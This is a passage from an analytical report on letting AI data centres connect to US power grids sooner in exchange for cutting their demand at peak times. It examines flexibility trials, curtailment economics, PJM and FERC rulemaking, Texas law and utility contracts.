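The mix of jobs in the Phoenix trial also made it easier to cut demand. Protected jobs took up between 0% and 44% of the chips in the four sets of work tested, whereas Ember expects 87% of the world's capacity to go to work that can't wait. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the Phoenix team let some inference jobs slow down and Ember treats inference as fixed. Jonathan Frankle of Databricks, which helped to design the trial, says in NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* that often only a small percentage of jobs truly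 can't be interrupted.

The trial partly addresses Mytton's worry about training. Colangelo and colleagues paused training jobs and resumed them from checkpoints, and they regard the lost time as negligible for runs lasting days or weeks. But their largest training job used only 64 chips, so the trial is weak evidence about runs that synchronise tens of thousands.

The London trial was a harder test of the controls than the one in Phoenix, where the team had measured each job's behaviour beforehand. In London new jobs started at random, and National Grid and EPRI sent instructions that Emerald AI hadn't seen in advance, some with no notice. The cluster shed 30% of its power within 40 seconds in one test and 40% in about a minute in another. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, reports that it met all of the more than 200 power targets. The listed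 workloads were all fine-tuning, though, so the trial shows little about serving live users.

The partners ran both trials and wrote the reports themselves. Ten of the Phoenix paper's 15 authors work for Emerald AI, and the London report names no outside funder. Self-reporting is normal for a first demonstration, but nobody independent has checked the results.

The results from the two clusters support the Duke estimate only in part. Both clusters could make the typical cut in the Duke study, which is about a quarter of their load for roughly two hours. A 25% cut is enough in 60% of the hours when the study's new load faces any curtailment, but the remaining hours include those that determine whether a region stays under its old peak. If 98 GW of new load could never cut more than 25%, regional peaks would exceed their past records by a combined total of about 74 GW.

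Colangelo and colleagues overlook the difference between the average cut and the deepest when they write that cutting roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for up to 100 GW. Those numbers resemble Duke's 0.5% case, in which 25% is the average and some cuts are deeper. To make the deep cuts, a data centre would need generators or batteries, or would have to stop most of its work. Colangelo and colleagues also describe 200 hours as far less than 1% of the time, but it is 2.3% of the year.

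The London cluster was also much smaller than a large data centre, which at 500 MW would be nearly 4,000 times its size. National Grid still estimates that the technology could free more than 2 GW across Britain, out of the 6 GW of data centres it expects by 2030, according to Enlit World's *AI demonstrates data centre demand management*. The partners' next project is Aurora, a site of nearly 100 MW in Virginia planned for 2026, where the software would also have to manage cooling across thousands of chips. In September 2026 Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched an alliance to promote flexible data centres, according to *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026).

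### What an hour of computing is worth

An operator that can cut its data centre's demand may still choose not to. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, has asked how much an hour of computing is worth to an operator compared with a faster grid connection.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, estimates that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, with gross margins above 90%. That is about $11.4 million per gigawatt-hour. The estimate applies to the most successful companies, so it gives a reasonable upper limit on the cost of curtailment.

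At Duke's 0.5% curtailment rate, a 1 GW data centre without backup power would lose 43.8 GWh of computing a year, worth $500 million. Connecting a year sooner would bring in $100 billion. Connecting a month sooner would bring in $8.3 billion, as much as the data centre would lose to curtailment in nearly 17 years. That ratio would be the same if computing were worth a tenth as much, because the gains and losses would shrink equally.

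The comparison omits the customers an operator could lose through unreliable service, and it assumes that the operator would otherwise wait. An operator who can get an on-site power plant quickly has less reason to accept cuts. SemiAnalysis estimates that 20 days of revenue would pay for the plant. For a company stuck in a long queue, accepting cuts in return for an earlier connection still looks very good. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, reports that large technology companies want such deals, although they and the utilities are still looking for common operating rules.

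Once a data centre is connected, its operator already has the benefit of an early start, and every gigawatt-hour it gives up costs it as much as $11.4 million. The operator will be tempted to keep computing unless it has backup power or the penalty for refusing to cut demand is larger than that loss.

### Whether the grid can rely on the cuts

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that checks whether PJM's markets are competitive, doesn't think PJM can rely on such promises yet. It makes this objection in a quarterly report announced in *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (13 November 2025).

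The monitor's scenario adds 20 GW of data centres to PJM, which is within the Duke estimate's range for the region. Latitude Media reports that if all 20 GW act as demand response, existing customers pay an extra $396 million a year. If 10% of the new load opts out, they pay an extra $5.48 billion, nearly 14 times as much.

Two gigawatts can raise costs that much because of how PJM buys capacity. It holds an auction to secure enough power plants and demand response for a future year, and the winners in an area generally receive the same price per megawatt. When supply is tight, a small shortfall can push the price to its maximum, and customers pay the higher price on all the capacity PJM buys. If a market buys 100 GW and a shortage raises the price by $50,000 per megawatt for the year, the bill goes up by $5 billion, even if only 2 GW of new demand caused the shortage. The monitor's larger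 figure assumes that the missing 2 GW does lead to scarcity prices.

Much of that money is a transfer from customers to the owners of existing power plants, which the monitor also objects to, rather than the cost of building 2 GW of supply. The scenario measures what happens when some data centres take firm service in a market with no surplus, and 2 GW of new factories would presumably have the same effect. Read that way, the numbers strongly support flexibility, since 18 GW of flexible load does far less harm than 2 GW of firm load.

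The monitor also worries that data centres will promise to cut their demand and then not do it. In PJM, demand response is voluntary and for emergencies only. The operator can ask a customer to reduce its demand but can't switch it off. If data centres don't make the cuts, PJM has to buy more backup capacity, and everyone pays for it. The monitor therefore endorses only data centres that bring their own new generation that matches their demand in location and timing.

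Critics accused the monitor of misunderstanding or opposing demand response. Arushi Sharma Frank was more sympathetic, although she advises Emerald AI. She told Latitude Media that PJM's programmes mostly bundle small customers, and that PJM cannot send real-time orders to a single large load at its own point on the grid. ERCOT can do that, and can also measure the response and penalise failure. She called the monitor's report "a hard indictment of the status quo" and thought the criticism was appropriate. She proposes letting the grid operator control large loads much as it controls power plants.

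Joe De Lia of the analytics firm Orennia said that PJM lacks the operating data to know whether these loads will cut their demand, and that data centres need a way to prove that they will. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research pointed out that many of the proposed designs, such as a very large site that can run entirely off the grid, don't yet exist.

Demand response has a better record in PJM than the monitor's tone implies. About 6,100 MW of it helped PJM through the heat of July 2026. But that is less than a third of the 20 GW in the scenario, and success with bundles of small customers doesn't show that a few enormous ones would respond as reliably. One small customer ignoring a request makes little difference, but a 1 GW campus doing so would leave PJM short by as much power as the failure of a large reactor.

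Firm data-centre load is already raising costs. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from PJM's last four capacity auctions to data centres (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). That is a little under $8 billion per auction, more than in the monitor's bad scenario. In November 2026 the monitor and state consumer advocates urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the demand forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

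## Checking the estimate against what grid operators, utilities and developers have done

By the end of June 2025, more than 40 media and trade outlets had covered "Rethinking Load Growth", according to Duke University, and it became the most-downloaded publication in the Nicholas Institute's two decades. Norris presented the findings to a House energy subcommittee in March 2025 and drew on them that November in a New York Times essay, "A Simple Fix to America's Soaring Electricity Prices". He later moved to Google, which wants faster connections for its own data centres. The move is a reason to read his later advocacy with some care, but it doesn't affect the 2025 calculation, which anyone can repeat.

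### How the condition dropped out

On the day the report came out, Varun Sivaram endorsed it in the Council on Foreign Relations article *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*. The subheading describes a system that "already has the capacity" for massive additions of data centres, without mentioning curtailment. Sivaram states the curtailment condition clearly in the article, but he also writes that roughly 100 GW could connect soon with no upgrades to power supply or delivery. The Duke calculation leaves out transmission, so it can't support the claim about delivery.

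Sivaram founded Emerald AI, the company behind the Phoenix and London trials, and the article discloses this. Like Colangelo and colleagues, he gives the average cut of 25% for about two hours but not the deepest cuts.

Other summaries were less accurate. Norris and colleagues' institute keeps a list of coverage, which includes a joint announcement by the power producer Constellation and the software firm GridBeyond. The summary is that large users would have to cut back for "just a few hours each year". "Rethinking Load Growth" gives 85 hours a year at its lowest curtailment rate and 366 for the 126 GW at the top of its range. Another entry, on a Financial Times article, mistakenly describes flexibility as using less power when demand is low, rather than when it is high.

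In a Kentucky rate case, a witness for several local groups cited Norris's essay at a hearing, and the commission's staff asked for a copy. Kentuckians for the Commonwealth's *Response to Commission Staff's Post-Hearing Request for Information* (2025) supplied the full report, including its curtailment rates and limitations.

It's harder to say how much the report changed what companies and governments did. Google cited it when announcing flexible agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, but Google had already been cutting its data centres' demand at peak times, and EPRI had already started DCFlex. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told federal regulators to consider faster connections for large loads that agree to curtailment or sit beside a power plant that can run on demand. That is close to the Duke group's idea, but the long connection queues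 gave him enough reason to act without the report.

### PJM tries to write the rule

PJM has gone furthest in trying to make the idea a general rule, and its attempt shows how much the estimate assumes. In August 2025 its staff proposed a category called non-capacity-backed load. PJM would not buy capacity for these customers or charge them for it, and they would cut their demand before others when supply ran short. If too few volunteered, PJM would assign new large loads to the category. Data-centre companies called this discriminatory, and other critics argued that PJM has no power over individual retail customers. PJM dropped the compulsory part, and in November its members failed to agree on any of the competing plans.

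PJM's board then decided the matter itself, telling staff on 16 January 2026 to design a system in which new large loads either bring their own new generation or accept curtailment before PJM calls on its paid demand response. According to *Develop Process to Provide Large Load Customers Flexibility to Connect*, a PJM problem statement from the utility company Exelon, the board thought it reasonable for data centres to run backup generators or reduce demand for a limited number of hours a year if that prevented a wider blackout.

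Exelon also explains why this is hard. PJM can't switch off a particular customer itself, so it depends on the utility. The utility needs a state-approved retail tariff that makes the customer's service interruptible. When power lines are short of capacity, PJM and the utilities would also need software to work out which customer must cut its demand, when, and by how much. Exelon describes these ideas as "in their infancy". It says that Dominion, the utility that serves Virginia's data-centre cluster, has a flexible tariff for constrained areas, but that the tariff isn't specific to each customer or tied to a strong curtailment tool.

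PJM filed its plan with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, on 31 July 2026. Allsup (2026), in *PJM's Big Experiment is About to Begin*, describes the main parts:

- A register would record the location, size and on-site generation of every large load above 50 MW.
- PJM would spend up to $20 billion on new capacity for data centres, first by matching them with developers and then through a one-time auction. It wanted 6.8 GW, the amount its last regular auction had failed to secure, although it expected to be 24 GW short by 2030.
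- From 2027, data centres that didn't bring enough capacity would take an "interim resource adequacy service" and cut their demand when supply was tight.

PJM left enforcement to states and utilities. States would decide whether data centres paid for the new capacity and whether they received anything for cutting demand. Mary Yang, a former PJM lawyer, told Allsup that if states did nothing, PJM would spread the cost over everyone, including households.

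PJM's plan included curtailment mostly as a threat. Yang thought PJM had designed the plan and its separate rules for data centres beside power plants "to push everybody to bring their own generation". The Duke calculation doesn't require data centres to do this.

### A bridge or a permanent arrangement

In its *Proposed Limited Curtailment Alternative V2* (2026), PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, accepts curtailment "as only a bridge" for data centres that are waiting to buy or build new capacity. No data centre could rely on it for more than three years. The proposal covers every data centre that was not online on 1 June 2026 and has no new generation of its own.

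Under this proposal, PJM would cut power to these data centres before declaring even the lowest level of emergency, and before using any paid demand response. It could also cut their power outside an emergency to fix a reliability problem. The cuts would last as long as the problem did, and if PJM needed to cut only part of the load, all data centres on the service would share the cut in proportion to their size. They would still pay the full price of capacity, because they use the system's capacity in most hours of the year.

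That last condition is open to dispute. Capacity payments cover the plants needed at times of greatest strain, and a data centre that actually switches off at those times doesn't add to that need. Part of the monitor's answer is that a cheap flexible service would give data centres little reason to leave it.

The monitor also objected that PJM's version had no clear link between failing to bring capacity and losing power. Without rules set in advance, a data centre couldn't plan for its cuts, and the shortage could fall on other customers. The monitor proposed sending instructions through an intermediary, as PJM already does for demand response, and penalising anyone who ignored them.

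In *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers*, a brief for state regulators, Walsh, Farmer and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view and want flexibility to be voluntary and long-term. Tim Profeta co-wrote both this brief and the original Duke estimate. Walsh and colleagues argue that a temporary commitment has some value, but that planners can leave out a power plant or power line only if they know the customer will still be flexible years later. They would exempt reliably flexible loads from any duty to bring new capacity, or count the promised cuts in demand as capacity.

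If flexible service ends after three years, the 76 GW of headroom only delays the need for new plants. If it is permanent, some of those plants may never be needed unless growth in other demand uses up the headroom.

### FERC rejects the plan

On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, including the interim service and the rules on bringing new capacity. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that it did so because the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. Critics had raised both objections to the 2025 proposal. The legal basis, according to the extract in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), is that the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states.

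The ruling doesn't settle whether PJM could use the monitor's version. The monitor argues that its plan stays within federal authority because it regulates the companies that buy wholesale power for data centres and would make curtailment a condition of that service rather than a product sold separately. FERC's concern about discrimination might still apply, since the monitor's rule singles out data centres.

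FERC had only partly approved the capacity purchase ten days earlier, because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed it. Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large loads, and the purchase could now be as small as 630 MW, according to analysts cited by Howland (2026) in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. That would be a fall of more than 90% in about three months, due to the revised forecasts rather than new supply.

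The fall in forecasts supports the argument in "Rethinking Load Growth" that flexibility is a hedge, because a utility that can connect customers without immediately building plants is less likely to pay for ones nobody needs. PJM had been ready to spend up to $20 billion. But the lower forecasts may only mean that utilities have become stricter about which projects they count, and some of that demand could return.

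In November PJM also proposed studying new large loads and new generators together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Faster studies would help, but they wouldn't create the class of customer the Duke estimate depends on. As of early December 2026, PJM has no general rule in force under which new data centres connect without capacity and are the first to lose power.

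In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create new transmission services for co-located loads, meaning customers that share a site with a power plant. One of these services is non-firm, and JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that the customer can draw grid power only when the lines have room and there is no emergency. PJM doesn't plan capacity for that demand or charge for it. This service is close to what the Duke calculation assumes, but it is available only to customers beside a generator. PJM filed its terms in February 2026, and FERC required further changes in June.

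### Rules elsewhere

On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the regional grid operators to defend their rules for large loads or propose new ones, but it has not issued the national rule that Wright asked for. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC left Wright's proposal open for possible action in regions without such an operator. Much of the Southeast has no regional operator, including Southern Company, which has 7.7 GW of the Duke estimate's headroom at the 0.5% rate. Any flexible service there depends mainly on the utility and its state regulators.

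Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to loads of 75 MW or more. Loads that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off when it would otherwise have to black out other customers. In an emergency, the operator can also tell large sites with backup generation to use it. The law creates a separate programme that pays volunteers to reduce demand.

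The Southwest Power Pool designed a conditional service for large loads that want to connect before firm service is available. In California, PG&E's Flex Connect does something similar on a smaller scale. Until PG&E finishes upgrading the local equipment, it limits a customer's power in the hours when that equipment is near capacity. Electric-vehicle charging was an early use.

| Rule or proposal | Who would face cuts | When | For how long |
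| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PJM's interim service (rejected) | New large loads without enough capacity of their own | When supply is tight, from 2027 | A "limited number of hours" a year, in the board's view |
| Market monitor's proposal | Data centres not online by June 2026 and without new generation | Before any emergency or paid demand response | Until the problem ends; three years at most on the service |
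| Non-firm service in PJM | Co-located loads that choose it | When lines are full or there is an emergency | Until conditions improve |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Loads of 75 MW or more, connected after 2025 | In grid emergencies | Until the emergency ends |
| Southwest Power Pool's conditional service | Large loads that choose it | When the grid can't serve them | Until firm service is available |
| PG&E's Flex Connect | Customers waiting for a local upgrade | When local equipment is near its limit | Until the upgrade is finished |
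| Walsh and colleagues' proposal | Large loads that volunteer | When the operator sends a signal | At least 4 hours per event and 2% of the hours in a year |

Only Walsh and colleagues give a number of hours, and it matches the Duke estimate well. Their minimum of 2% of a year is 175 hours, compared with 177 in Duke's 0.5% case. Four hours is longer than the average event at any of the headline rates. The 1% case requires about twice as many hours as their minimum.

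The depth of the cuts matches the estimate less closely. Walsh and colleagues suggest that a flexible load should be able to cut at least half its demand. With 98 GW of new load, that minimum could still leave regional peaks a combined 49 GW above their past records. Regulators who want the full headroom would have to ask for deeper cuts in about the worst 22 hours of the year.

The Texas law allows deeper cuts, since the operator can disconnect a site completely, but it sets the order in which customers lose power when the grid is failing. The Duke calculation also needs cuts outside emergencies. A planner who approves new load because it can be disconnected in an emergency still needs enough supply for the other hours when the grid is strained.

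Connection studies are another obstacle. Walsh and colleagues report that utilities usually model a large load at its full demand under the worst conditions and ignore any promise to reduce it. Utilities then plan the same upgrades as they would for a firm customer, so the data centre gains little by being flexible. They could change this assumption without waiting for a national rule.

### Contracts, emergencies and private power plants

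Google's agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority are the best-known commercial contracts for flexible data centres. They show that a large technology company will agree in writing to be flexible. But even if each covered a gigawatt, which would be a lot for one company and one utility, together they would be less than 3% of the estimated 76 GW.

No one appears to have published a reliable national count of flexible data-centre load that is connected or under contract. The projects with known sizes are small, and reaching 76 GW would take about 760 sites like Emerald AI's Aurora. PJM's interim service would have started in 2027 and has no customers. The estimate is still only a possibility, but slow progress by late 2026 is at most weak evidence against it, because a data centre takes about two years to build and most of these rules are newer than that.

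Real emergencies have so far provided little evidence either way. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to backup power almost at once, and the grid lost roughly 1,500 MW of demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, investigated the event as a hazard because a sudden loss of demand can also destabilise the grid. The event showed that backup systems can take over quickly and on a large scale, but planned curtailment would also require data centres to reduce their demand gradually, on instruction, and restore it on schedule.

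During a winter storm in January 2026, the Department of Energy issued emergency orders that let grid operators, including ERCOT, call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites. The need for these orders suggests that operators couldn't rely on the generators under ordinary rules. Permission to run the generators also doesn't show how much they reduced demand on the grid. Walsh and colleagues are cautious about backup generators, which companies install for rare emergencies, and prefer batteries, on-site plants built for regular use, or reductions in computing.

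Many developers are still asking for firm service or planning their own plants. Developers have presumably requested firm service for most of the 21 GW of large loads in PJM's forecast. In Texas, they have announced 40 GW of on-site generation, almost three times ERCOT's headroom in the Duke estimate's 1% case, though they won't build all of it. Yang expects data centres in PJM to bring their own capacity "as the default".

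A data centre with its own power plant fits the Duke estimate's assumptions if it draws from the grid for most of the year and runs the plant at peak times. If it runs the plant all year, it uses none of the grid's headroom. Which option developers choose depends partly on whether a utility will offer them an early connection in return for cutting their grid demand at the peak.

Developers seem more willing to accept such a deal than before. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Allsup that data-centre developers had originally said no flexibility was acceptable, but that some of it "suddenly becomes acceptable" when the alternative is no connection. A year or two earlier, she said, they could threaten to build elsewhere, and states eager for the tax revenue would give way. That threat is much weaker now that most regions are short of power.
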